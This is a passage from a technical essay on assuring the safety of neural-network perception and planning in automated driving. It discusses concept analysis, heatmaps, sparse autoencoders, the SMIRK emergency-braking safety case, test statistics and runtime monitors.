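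In another test, Oh and Lee inserted a sentence into the input for videos of normal driving. Even with no added text, Qwen with counterfactual reasoning wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 69% of these videos, compared with 25% for Qwen without counterfactual reasoning. Adding a sentence about a hazard raised the 69% to 72.25%, and adding a harmless sentence raised it to 78.75%. The added text clearly influenced the decision, but not in a way that made sense given its meaning.

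This evidence is limited because the five models are small and averaged only about 50% to 60% in telling accidents from ordinary traffic, so they may have interpreted the videos too poorly for any explanation to help. Oh and Lee also say their conclusions may not hold for closed or specialised driving models. Running each unaltered video twice would be a useful control, because a model that generates words partly at random will sometimes change its decision without any mask.

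A stated reason is therefore weak evidence of the cue a model used. It would be good evidence only if the reason depended on the image and the decision depended on the reason, and engineers need to test these two conditions separately. If a model's stated reason for braking is a cyclist, they can remove the cyclist from the images and check whether both the reason and the braking disappear. They can also leave the images unchanged, replace "cyclist" in the reason with something harmless, and check whether the model still brakes. The counterfactual models would probably fail the first test, even though their reasoning affects their decisions.

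Counterfactual reasoning can also improve a driving model's nuScenes score for the wrong reason, by making the model turn less often. In Oh and Lee's comparison on everyday scenes, adding it reduced the share of planned paths that moved at least half a metre sideways from 6.58% to 1.93%. Among left turns of at least that size, the share fell from 32.14% to 11.19%. Most human drivers in the data were going straight, so a model that seldom turns can have a low average path error.

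### What a planning score can verify

A safety case for a modular system might require the network to detect pedestrians reliably enough for the car to brake in time. Good planned paths don't show that an end-to-end model meets this requirement. VAD's path error was 0.37 m when its detection score was 45.5 and 0.46 m when its detection score was zero, so a low path error is almost no evidence that the model can detect a pedestrian.

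Good perception doesn't guarantee good planning either. When Li and colleagues gave the model a false speed reading, its detection score stayed at 45.5 but its planned paths became useless. An excellent result from testing perception separately therefore supports a claim about the car's behaviour only if the planner uses what the perception part finds. None of these experiments involved a car on sale, so carmakers would have to establish whether the planners in their own models do this.

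Object removal, which exposed the link between cars and sidewalks, also works well here. Engineers can take recordings in which the human driver braked for a pedestrian, erase the pedestrian, and count how often the planned path changes. The samples should come from the second or so before the driver touched the brake, when the car's speed and acceleration do not yet reflect the braking. If the model plans the same path with and without the pedestrian, its perception score is irrelevant to that situation.

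Such a dependence is also hard to capture in a list of triggering conditions for ISO 21448. For a planner that waits for signs of braking, the triggering condition is any hazard that appears while the car is driving steadily, which covers most emergencies. Closed-loop tests of sudden hazards would reveal the failure even if nobody had guessed its cause. A separate emergency braking system is easier to verify because its engineers can design the brake command to depend on the detector's output.

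## Looking for human concepts inside a pedestrian detector

Erasing a pedestrian from a recording can show whether a planner responds to her, but only if someone thinks of that test. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a doctoral dissertation on computer vision in cars, Schwalbe (2022) proposes looking for evidence inside the network. Many safety requirements, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", refer to things that people can name. A typical detector reports boxes for a few classes and has no output for eyes, so an engineer cannot check this requirement directly. Concept analysis searches the network's internal values for a concept that a person has chosen, which supplies the missing output without changing the detector.

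### Finding a leg among the activations

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid that covers the image, with a list of numbers, the activations, at every position. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, starts with a concept such as "leg" and a set of photographs with the leg pixels marked. A small linear model then learns to predict the marks from the activations:

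c(p) = σ(w·h(p) + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

h(p) is the list of activations at position p, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. σ turns w·h(p) + b into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b. Suppose there are two activations per position, w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A position with h = (2, 1) gives c = σ(2) = 0.88, which counts as leg, while h = (0.5, 1) gives c = σ(−1) = 0.27, which does not.

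The model has to be this simple because a large one could learn to recognise legs by itself from almost any description of the image. Its success would then show little about the detector.

To measure how well the model locates the concept, Schwalbe enlarges its output to the size of the image, marks every pixel above 0.5, and computes the intersection over union for the whole test set:

set IoU = Σᵢ |Mᵢ ∩ Pᵢ| / Σᵢ |Mᵢ ∪ Pᵢ|

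Mᵢ is the set of pixels labelled as the concept in image i, and Pᵢ is the set that the model marks. The labels take little work to make, because MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, already records the positions of people's joints. Schwalbe drew lines between joints for legs and arms, and dots for eyes, hands and feet.

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) applied the method to two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They used one layer of each detector for each concept.

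| Set IoU in the tests by Schwalbe and colleagues | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.424 | 0.296 |
| Leg | 0.264 | 0.246 |
| Arm | 0.254 | 0.242 |
| Ankle | 0.132 | 0.059 |
| Wrist | 0.119 | 0.069 |
| Whole person (detector's own output) | 0.810 | 0.684 |

Small, harmless position errors partly explain the low values for body parts. If a label marks a leg as a line 10 pixels wide and the model places it 5 pixels to one side, the IoU is only 5/15, or 0.33. Errors of that size are hard to avoid because one position in a deep layer's grid often covers 16 or 32 pixels. Schwalbe also reports that the method she started from averaged less than 0.05 for parts of objects, which a model could reach by marking every pixel. The activations evidently contain some information about body parts, but a safety case could hardly cite 0.264 as proof that a detector has learned the concept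 of a leg. Fitting the same linear models to an untrained network would give a useful baseline.

Schwalbe (2021) also tested whether networks represent a body part the same way at different distances. She sorted people by their estimated height in the image and fitted a separate model for each size group. In the layers that worked best, the weights for a single group pointed in much the same direction as those for all sizes together, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Models fitted to one size group sometimes did worse on that group than models fitted to all sizes. She concludes that the networks, which included Mask R-CNN, represent body parts mostly independently of size.

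That is reassuring for a detector that has to find people both near and far, but the smallest group began at about a fifth of the image height. For a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels and an image 400 pixels high, a 1.7 m tall pedestrian is that small at 15 m, so the result does not cover people further away.

### A leg without a person

With these models attached, engineers can check the rule that a body part implies a person. Schwalbe and colleagues gave each statement a truth value between 0 and 1, an approach called fuzzy logic. Let a be the degree to which a pixel shows a body part, and b the detector's confidence that the pixel lies in a person's box. In one version, the truth of "if body part, then person" is

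F = 1 − a + a·b

and the alarm is 1 − F = a·(1 − b). If the leg model gives 0.9 and the detector gives 0.95 for a person, the alarm is 0.045. If the detector gives only 0.2, the alarm rises to 0.72. The check needs no labels, so it could run while the car is driving.

For whole images, they averaged the alarm over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and took the highest average. They then compared these alarms with the places where the detector had missed a person. They used a common measure, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a miss gets a higher alarm than a randomly chosen image without one. It was 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.70 for EfficientDet, where guessing would give 0.5. For single pixels, the figures were 0.83 and 0.85.

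Schwalbe and colleagues describe this as uncovering a substantial share of the errors. For EfficientDet, they report one setting that catches at least 98% of faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms are correct. But if nearly 60% of the images were faulty for this detector, which would fit the other published scores, raising an alarm on every image would do about as well. A stricter setting is more useful because at least 95% of its alarms are correct, though it may catch only a tenth of the faulty images.

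The rule can also miss pedestrians because the leg model and the detector use the same activations. If a pedestrian in a dark coat does not register in those activations, both models miss the pedestrian and the rule raises no alarm. An engineer therefore could not treat this check as an independent safeguard in a fault tree, as one could perhaps treat a radar.

The most valuable results came from the images that broke the rule most clearly. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for example by an object or the edge of the picture. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when something in front of a person divided the body into parts, and it confused features of people with those of animals and puppets. An engineer can turn each finding into a triggering condition and collect more images to test it. The number of examples behind the findings is not given, so they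 suggest what to test but don't show how often the detectors fail.

### Information that the network may not use

Tests by Zou and Marttinen on vision-language models suggest that a network can hold information that its output does not reflect. A detector could therefore have a high set IoU for "leg" and still recognise pedestrians by the crosswalk beneath them.

This objection affects any claim that the detector recognises people for the right reasons, but not the alarm, which only needs the leg to be readable. If a leg is readable and the detector reports no person, that is suspicious whether or not the detector normally uses legs.

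The best reply is to change the activations and observe the output. Engineers can remove the concept's direction from a layer,

h′ = h − ((h·w) / (w·w))·w

and run the rest of the network on h′. In the example above, h = (2, 1) becomes (0.8, 1.6), for which w·h′ is zero, and the leg model no longer finds a leg. If the person's box disappears as well, the detector depended on that direction. As a control, the engineers should remove random directions with an equally large effect on the activations.

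A less demanding version, which Schwalbe mentions in her 2021 paper, is TCAV. It calculates how fast the output would change if the activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. TCAV works with concepts that belong to a whole image, and she left extending it to concepts with a specific location in the image, such as legs, to future work. Her body-part experiments measured what the networks represent and how consistent their outputs were, without this kind of intervention.

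Intervening on a concept is also less precise than erasing an object from a photograph. Schwalbe found that the directions for leg and foot are similar, as are those for arm and hand, so removing one concept of a pair weakens the other. The altered activations may also be unlike any that a real image produces, in which case the network's response to them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the road.

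### Heatmaps and the horse classifier

Concept analysis searches a network for a named concept, whereas heatmap methods mark the pixels that contributed to a single decision. One heatmap method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network. It divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, a unit with a relevance of 2 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score.

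*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to two classifiers with excellent test scores on PASCAL VOC, a public set of photographs. For one classifier, the heatmaps of horse pictures highlighted the lower left corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, a small line of text that nobody had noticed among nearly 10,000 images.

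Two interventions confirmed the finding. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats such behaviour as the use of a shortcut.

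The classifier that used the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older design, although people often tell this story about deep networks. The deep network in the comparison relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its decision. However, it had learned to use a different shortcut, the padding that the software added at the borders of pictures to make them square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

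Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the padding when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye. They found it only after a program grouped heatmaps with similar patterns, so that a person had to check only a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. A carmaker could use the same procedure to find, for example, a windscreen reflection that appears only in recordings from one city.

However, a convincing heatmap may reveal little about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposes testing a heatmap method by replacing the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and computing the heatmap again. Random weights contain nothing learned from the data, so a method that produces nearly the same heatmap cannot help find faults in what the network learned. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable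 AI* (2024), the methods that failed included guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result of the test depends on the images. It finds that guided backpropagation and the plain version of the method both pass on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. It also points out that nobody knows what the correct heatmap would look like. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to detectors. A carmaker should run these tests on its own network and heatmap method before relying on the heatmaps.

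This dispute doesn't undermine the horse result, because the evidence for it came from cutting and pasting the tag, and the heatmap only indicated where to cut. Even a correct heatmap shows only which part of the image the network used, not which feature it used there. If a heatmap highlights the pixels around a pedestrian's shoes, the network may be using the shoes, the texture of the road or the dark line where they meet.

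### What KI Absicherung delivered

Both of Schwalbe's body-part papers received funding from KI Absicherung ("AI safeguarding"), a project backed by the German economics ministry. The project's stated vision was to make the safety of AI functions for highly automated driving provable. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, says the project's test case was detecting pedestrians in single camera or lidar frames. The project linked requirements, training data, tests and evidence in an assurance case for a particular operational design domain.

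The project's support for work on explanation helped produce the improved form of concept analysis, the labels for body parts and the rule check. The 2023 overview illustrates the check with "head implies person", although the published experiment used eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. The dissertation adds a template for the safety argument, which sorts a network's errors into failures to generalise, lack of robustness and faults in its internal logic. Concept analysis is meant to provide evidence about faults in the internal logic.

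The overview also sets a standard for such evidence: a method must measure what the argument needs, engineers must apply it correctly, and it must be known to work. Concept analysis does not yet meet the last condition. Mask R-CNN's outputs satisfied the body-part rule slightly better than EfficientDet's (average truth values of 0.991 and 0.977), and Mask R-CNN was also the better detector. But two detectors are too few to show that a higher consistency score means fewer missed pedestrians. "Provable" was therefore still an aim, and the dissertation says that gaps in the evidence remain.

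### Searching without a list

Concept analysis cannot find a cue that nobody has thought of. A team that tests for legs, arms and eyes will get good or bad scores for legs, arms and eyes, and will learn nothing about a dark line under a car. Sparse autoencoders avoid the need for a list. They learn to rewrite a layer's activations x as a combination of recurring patterns:

x ≈ D·z

The columns of D are the patterns, and each entry of z, here called a unit, measures how strongly one pattern is present. Training minimises the difference between x and D·z while allowing only a few units to be active at once. The method is meant to separate features that overlap through superposition. A person then looks at the images that activate a unit most strongly and tries to name what they have in common.

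*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, July 2026) applied this method to two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPAD. GTRS rates many possible paths and has separate outputs for collisions, progress, traffic lights and other criteria. Its autoencoder had 256 units, of which 64 could be active at a time. Some units responded to intersections and lane markings, others to straight roads, and several to a car ahead, depending on its distance, type and colour.

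One of the car-ahead units also influenced the traffic-light score. Cars often stand in front of the camera at red lights, so the model had apparently learned to associate a close car with a red light. Motzkus and Bernhard consider such correlations intuitively plausible but not causally grounded. A red light with no car waiting at it would test this link, but they do not report that test, so it is unknown whether GTRS would run the light.

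Just as VAD barely used its cameras, iPAD seems to get nothing from its rear camera, since removing that camera's image did not change the units' activations. A safety case for such a model could not count the rear camera as a source of evidence for planning, even if the camera worked perfectly.

The study also supports the objection that a network may not use what it represents. In one scene, the units with the strongest activation differed clearly from those with the most influence on the chosen path. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore replaced the values of individual units with their averages and measured the effect on each score, the intervention that the body-part experiments lacked.

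They also switched three units off permanently, one because it lowered several scores and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original model without an autoencoder. Compliance with the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so part of the gain came from more cautious driving.

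The improvement is large, but switching off the three units may not account for all of it. Inserting an autoencoder changes the driving score even with nothing switched off, because D·z is never an exact copy of x. One version with 1,024 units scored 0.552 this way, also better than the original model. Switching off three randomly chosen units would show how much of the gain depends on which units are chosen. The three units also had no stated meaning in this experiment, so the result is better evidence that they influence driving than that their role is understood.

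In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) measured how much the units depend on the camera. Their planner receives one front camera image, the car's recent motion and a route command (left, right or straight). They combined 9,000 images with each of the three commands and two motion histories, then calculated how much of the variation in the units each input explained.

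| Source of variation in the tests by Gagvani and colleagues | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with command or motion | 18.5% |
| Command alone | 26.1% |
| Motion alone | 24.0% |
| Command and motion together | 16.9% |

Two thirds of the variation therefore did not come from the image. The exact shares depend on the two motion histories, since more extreme ones would make motion look more important. The route command could be identified from groups of units with 98.3% accuracy, but this is less surprising given that the planner had received that command as an input.

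In some cases, the image did affect the planned path. When Gagvani and colleagues edited only the traffic light, from green to red, the plan changed from driving on to a full stop. To test whether the units that responded to such edits also caused the braking, they directly strengthened each responsive unit for red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians, and measured the change in braking. The direction of this change matched the unit's response in 61% of cases, compared with about half by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. A unit's response to an edit such as an added pedestrian therefore predicted very little about its effect on braking.

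Imperfect image edits may account for some of this mismatch, and the tests were all open-loop. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a unit labeled "pedestrian" makes the car stop for one. Motzkus and Bernhard add that a sparse autoencoder does not guarantee a well-defined concept for every unit, and that a complete dictionary is generally not feasible. Engineers can still use the units with a clear meaning to choose which images to edit, objects to erase or streets to photograph next.

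## A published safety case and what its test scores can show

Engineers who discover a suspicious feature must still work out how it affects the claim that a car is safe. This is easiest to follow in a complete safety case, but few are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that researchers built with several Swedish engineering companies. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its code and 185 GB of images are also public.

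### From a hazard to a number

SMIRK combines a radar with a camera. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks.

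The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the network, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument, and the whole process produces 34 items, such as requirements, datasets and test results.

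Borg and colleagues began with two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which may be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for no reason, which may be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it. They therefore required SMIRK to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To meet this requirement, the network has to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar estimates less than four seconds to collision, and the system has to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. This assumes that pedestrians will resemble the training data and that anything else will not.

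The SMIRK team then set numerical limits, such as finding 93% of pedestrians within 80 m. They took that figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance rather than deriving it from a calculation of acceptable risk, and they checked by testing that SMIRK could meet it.

The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads between green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at speeds up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed.

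The images show eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue, each in 616 scripted scenes, plus five geometric shapes that should not trigger braking. The developers trained the network on three of the figures and a cylinder, then tested it on two other figures, a sphere and a cone. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network then verified it on a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

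The argument for the network depends largely on this verification. Its claims are that the results meet the requirements, that the verification images are sufficient to test the intent of the requirements, and that the test platform is representative of the platform SMIRK will run on. The last claim is easy to support because SMIRK runs only in the simulator.

### What the tests found

| Verification results for SMIRK | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
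|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the monitor, the network produced more false detections than the limit allowed. About half of them were pyramids, and the rest were children whose predicted boxes did not match the true ones closely enough. The monitor rejected every geometric shape and brought false detections well below the limit.

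The monitor also rejected pedestrians that the network had correctly detected, and the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927. The monitor runs only after the network has detected a pedestrian, so it cannot recover any that the network missed.

The sequence results do not meet the requirement as written, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The measured rate was 2.3%, which passes in the published evaluation because the limit used there is 3%.

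The larger problem is that most of the additional misses were of the construction worker, the only man in the verification images. With the monitor switched on, misses rose from 54 to 2,600 for him, from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child, who was usually missed beyond 80 m. The totals show that all the additional misses were within 50 m. Since every pedestrian appeared in the same scenes, about 29,000 of the images within 50 m must show the worker, and SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of them.

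That figure is above the 7% limit, and SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues do not report the figure. They checked the limits separately only for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 m.

The people in the monitor's training data were two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the monitor may well have rejected the worker because of the worker's clothing. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK continues to treat that object as an anomaly.

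Tests of the whole system did not reveal this. From 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and figure, the team selected 25 scenarios that covered every pair of values. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. Four of the scenarios included the construction worker. If SMIRK failed to brake for him 9% of the time, and the runs were independent, it would still have a 69% chance of braking in all four.

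### Where a strange feature would surface

The requirements for SMIRK describe what the network must output, so the network can meet them with any feature that produces the right output on the test images. SMIRK's developers gave interpretability only medium priority, and the network does not explain its decisions. Testers could therefore find a counterintuitive feature mainly by choosing data that exposes it.

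The data requirements describe variety in human terms. The images have to cover every distance from 10 to 100 m, every viewing angle, speeds from standing to running, and partial views. The requirements don't call for any pedestrians without shadows. If the simulator draws shadows, every pedestrian would have one at her feet because the sun is always overhead, and the network could have learned to rely on it.

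That would do no harm within SMIRK's operational design domain. It would become dangerous if another team extended the domain to cloudy days, and the existing safety case would give that team no reason to test for it.

In one instance, the choice of data did expose a shortcut. Borg and colleagues found that the network could not tell people from geometric shapes until they added images of a cylinder to the training data. The simulated scenes contain only what a script places in them, so before that, the network could identify pedestrians in the training images by treating anything standing in the field as one. Cylinders made up only 0.23% of the development images.

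The cylinder helped only partly, since the network still mistook some cones, spheres and pyramids for people. Cones caused about twice as many false detections as spheres, and the verification report mentions pyramids but not cubes. The network may therefore have learned to respond to shapes that narrow towards the top. Turning the pyramid upside down would test this guess.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) explains that under AMLAS, developers may have to return to an earlier stage, such as data management, when a network fails a requirement during verification. SMIRK's monitor had already rejected all the shapes, so the team could meet the requirement without finding out which features the network had detected in both a pyramid and a person.

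With more recent methods, engineers can formally record such suspicions in the safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, in which engineers write them as explicit counterarguments, called defeaters. For SMIRK, they could attach "the network may rely on shadows" to the claim that the verification images are sufficient, and leave that claim open until they have tested whether the network does.

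An engineer still has to think of the defeater. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) offers a starting point by deriving hazards from each known limitation of perception networks and assigning a risk level to each. The resulting entries are general, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data, so finding the particular shadow or outline still requires experiments on the network.

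*PCICF* (2025) criticises the SMIRK images as insufficiently representative of inner-city crossings because they show only one pedestrian at a time, and it adds groups of up to three. This is a fair reason not to reuse the images for city driving, but it is not an objection to the original safety case, which covers only country roads.

### What a test score licenses

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

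(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The 25 scenarios in which SMIRK always braked give an upper bound of 11% on its rate of failing to brake. Even this bound is optimistic, because the team chose the scenarios to cover combinations of values instead of drawing them at random.

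The verification set's 208,884 images are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The camera took ten images per second, so neighbouring images are nearly identical, and all the images with people come from 1,848 scenes. If the claim is that SMIRK recognises people who were not in its training data, the sample is the three such people in the verification set. Even if the network recognised all three perfectly and they were a random sample of pedestrians, the exact formula for n = 3 gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate.

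Like any test score, the bound holds only for the distribution the test cases came from. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore requires the test data to be representative.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that a representative test must cover every relevant situation, in the same proportions as in use. These proportions affect the miss rate on the SMIRK verification set. The construction worker appears in a third of its pedestrian images, and the overall miss rate of 3.2% is an average of about 9% for him and less than 1% for each of the other pedestrians. On a road where construction workers were rare, the average would be much lower, and beside a construction site it would be higher.

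The following invented example applies this to a feature that nobody has noticed. A detector finds 99.5% of pedestrians who have a shadow at their feet, but only 60% of those who do not. If q is the share of pedestrians without a shadow, the detector misses

miss rate = (1 − q) · 0.5% + q · 40%

In the test set, 2% of pedestrians lack a shadow, and the miss rate is 1.3%. In use, the car also drives under heavy cloud and at dusk, so 30% of pedestrians lack a shadow. The miss rate is then about 12.4%, nearly ten times as high, although the detector has not changed. Under SMIRK's 7% limit, the detector would pass the test easily but fail in use. Its miss rate would exceed the limit once more than about 16% of pedestrians had no shadow.

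A larger test of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the miss rate, but that estimate would still not apply to the road. With 10,000 independent cases, engineers could place the miss rate between about 1.1% and 1.5%, and with a million, between 1.27% and 1.31%.

The invented detector has a real counterpart in MonoDepth, which overlooked a fridge on the road until researchers drew a shadow beneath it.

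### Fifty networks from one recipe

Networks with equal test scores can have different weaknesses, a problem called underspecification. In the cow classifier, the starting values alone determined the answer for a cow on a beach. Larger networks usually start from random values too, and they receive the training images in random order. Both depend on a number called the seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when only such arbitrary choices change.

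D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, on ImageNet, varying the seed and how they initialized the newly added part. They tested all the networks on ordinary images, images with strong artificial corruptions, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

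| Average accuracy in the tests by D'Amour and colleagues (standard deviation in percentage points) | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

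The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary images, but on pixelated images most scored between about 15% and 25%. Accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting which copies would handle a corruption such as pixelation best, and copies that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on another.

The evidence is weaker for natural changes. On ObjectNet, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point, although this was more than random errors would explain. Pairs of copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary images and on 50.9% of ObjectNet images of the same kinds of object, but some of that increase is inevitable when most answers are wrong. The corruptions were at their strongest setting, and none of these networks was an object detector for driving.

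Another of their experiments more closely resembles a change of hardware in a car. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies differed more on those images than on the ordinary test.

Evidence from such tests therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested, so a safety case cannot extend it to others made by the same procedure. If the SMIRK team retrained its network with a new seed, the new version might match the old score and still respond differently to pyramids or construction workers. A carmaker can also use this variation by training several networks and choosing the one that does best on difficult images. It would then need new difficult images to measure that network fairly, because its first score may be partly luck.

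### Subgroups and edited images

Reporting results separately for each group is the obvious way to address a misleading average. In the invented example, sorting 10,000 test cases by whether there is a shadow would give a group of 200 without one. The detector would miss about 80 of these, enough to show a problem without any statistical analysis.

Separate results also remain useful when conditions change. An engineer who knows both miss rates can put any value of q into the formula and calculate the miss rate for a cloudy region without running new tests. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a similar approach for safety-relevant learned components. It divides the operational design domain into situations by weather, lighting and other conditions, and gives each component a probabilistic guarantee for each situation.

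The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the groups. SMIRK's developers chose distance, walking speed, sex, age and whether the edge of the image cut off part of the person. They did not choose clothing, and the problem with the construction worker is visible only because he is the one man in the verification set. If the set had also included a man in a suit, the average for men would have hidden the construction worker's misses.

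Abrecht and colleagues argue that no list of relevant properties can be complete, because a description of the operational design domain cannot go down to the level of pixels. They suggest recording data in varied real conditions, so that the data includes, by chance, details nobody has specified. A simulator offers little such variation, and in the SMIRK scenes almost nothing varied by chance except the clouds.

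Small groups also need many test cases. To show at 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians without a shadow, engineers need to test it on 300 such pedestrians and find no misses. If 2% of pedestrians lack a shadow, engineers would have to collect about 15,000 pedestrians at random to get those 300. They can collect the rare cases deliberately instead, as long as they weight each group by its share on the road when they calculate the overall miss rate.

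An intervention test needs far fewer images. Engineers could take 300 pictures of pedestrians with shadows, erase only the shadows, and run the detector again. If the share of pedestrians it finds falls from 99.5% to about 60%, the missing shadows caused the drop. The test takes even less work in a simulator. If its simulator allows it, the SMIRK team could switch off shadows and rerun all 4,928 scripted scenes with people.

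Such a test measures how strongly the detector depends on shadows, but not how often pedestrians lack them, so the safety case needs both figures. Someone also has to suspect that the detector relies on shadows before they can design the test. Candidate features to test can come from the methods for looking inside a network, or from a list of everything that is the same in all the training images. For SMIRK, that list would include the overhead sun, the green fields and the absence of other traffic.

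### Monitors and second sensors

If engineers cannot list every weakness in advance, the car might detect unfamiliar situations while driving. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, here 1,024, and then tries to reconstruct the original. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training data. The monitor calculates

error = (1/m) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

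where the xᵢ are the m values of the original image and the x′ᵢ are those of the reconstruction. It rejects the image if the error exceeds 0.004.

The monitor's results depend on how much of the camera image it receives. When Borg and colleagues gave it the whole image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a geometric shape changed too little of the picture to be detected. They therefore gave it only the area around the detected object. It was still unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

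A monitor of this kind measures how unusual an image is, not whether the network's answer is right. The framework by Schmidt and colleagues likewise checks for inputs that are rare in the training data, with one part for unknown objects and another for changes to the whole image, such as fog. Either system might detect a kangaroo or a snowstorm. But an image of a pedestrian without a shadow on a dull afternoon contains only familiar parts, so a monitor is unlikely to reject it. With the construction worker, the monitor made the opposite error and rejected correct answers. Before it intervened, the network had recognised him correctly in nearly every image.

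Some monitors use the network's uncertainty instead. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) applies such a monitor to an object detector for automated parking and connects evidence from operation to confidence in parts of the safety case. The monitor would help if the detector were unsure about pedestrians without shadows. But a network that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong, so engineers should test the monitor on the same edited images as the detector.

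Repeated observations provide another safeguard, but only against errors that do not persist. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. If the detector misses the vehicle in nine consecutive images, the tracking software loses it, and five more consecutive misses lead to a crash. If each image had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. But if one vehicle in 1,000 lacks a cue that the detector needs, and the detector misses that vehicle in every image, the probability is at least 1 in 1,000.

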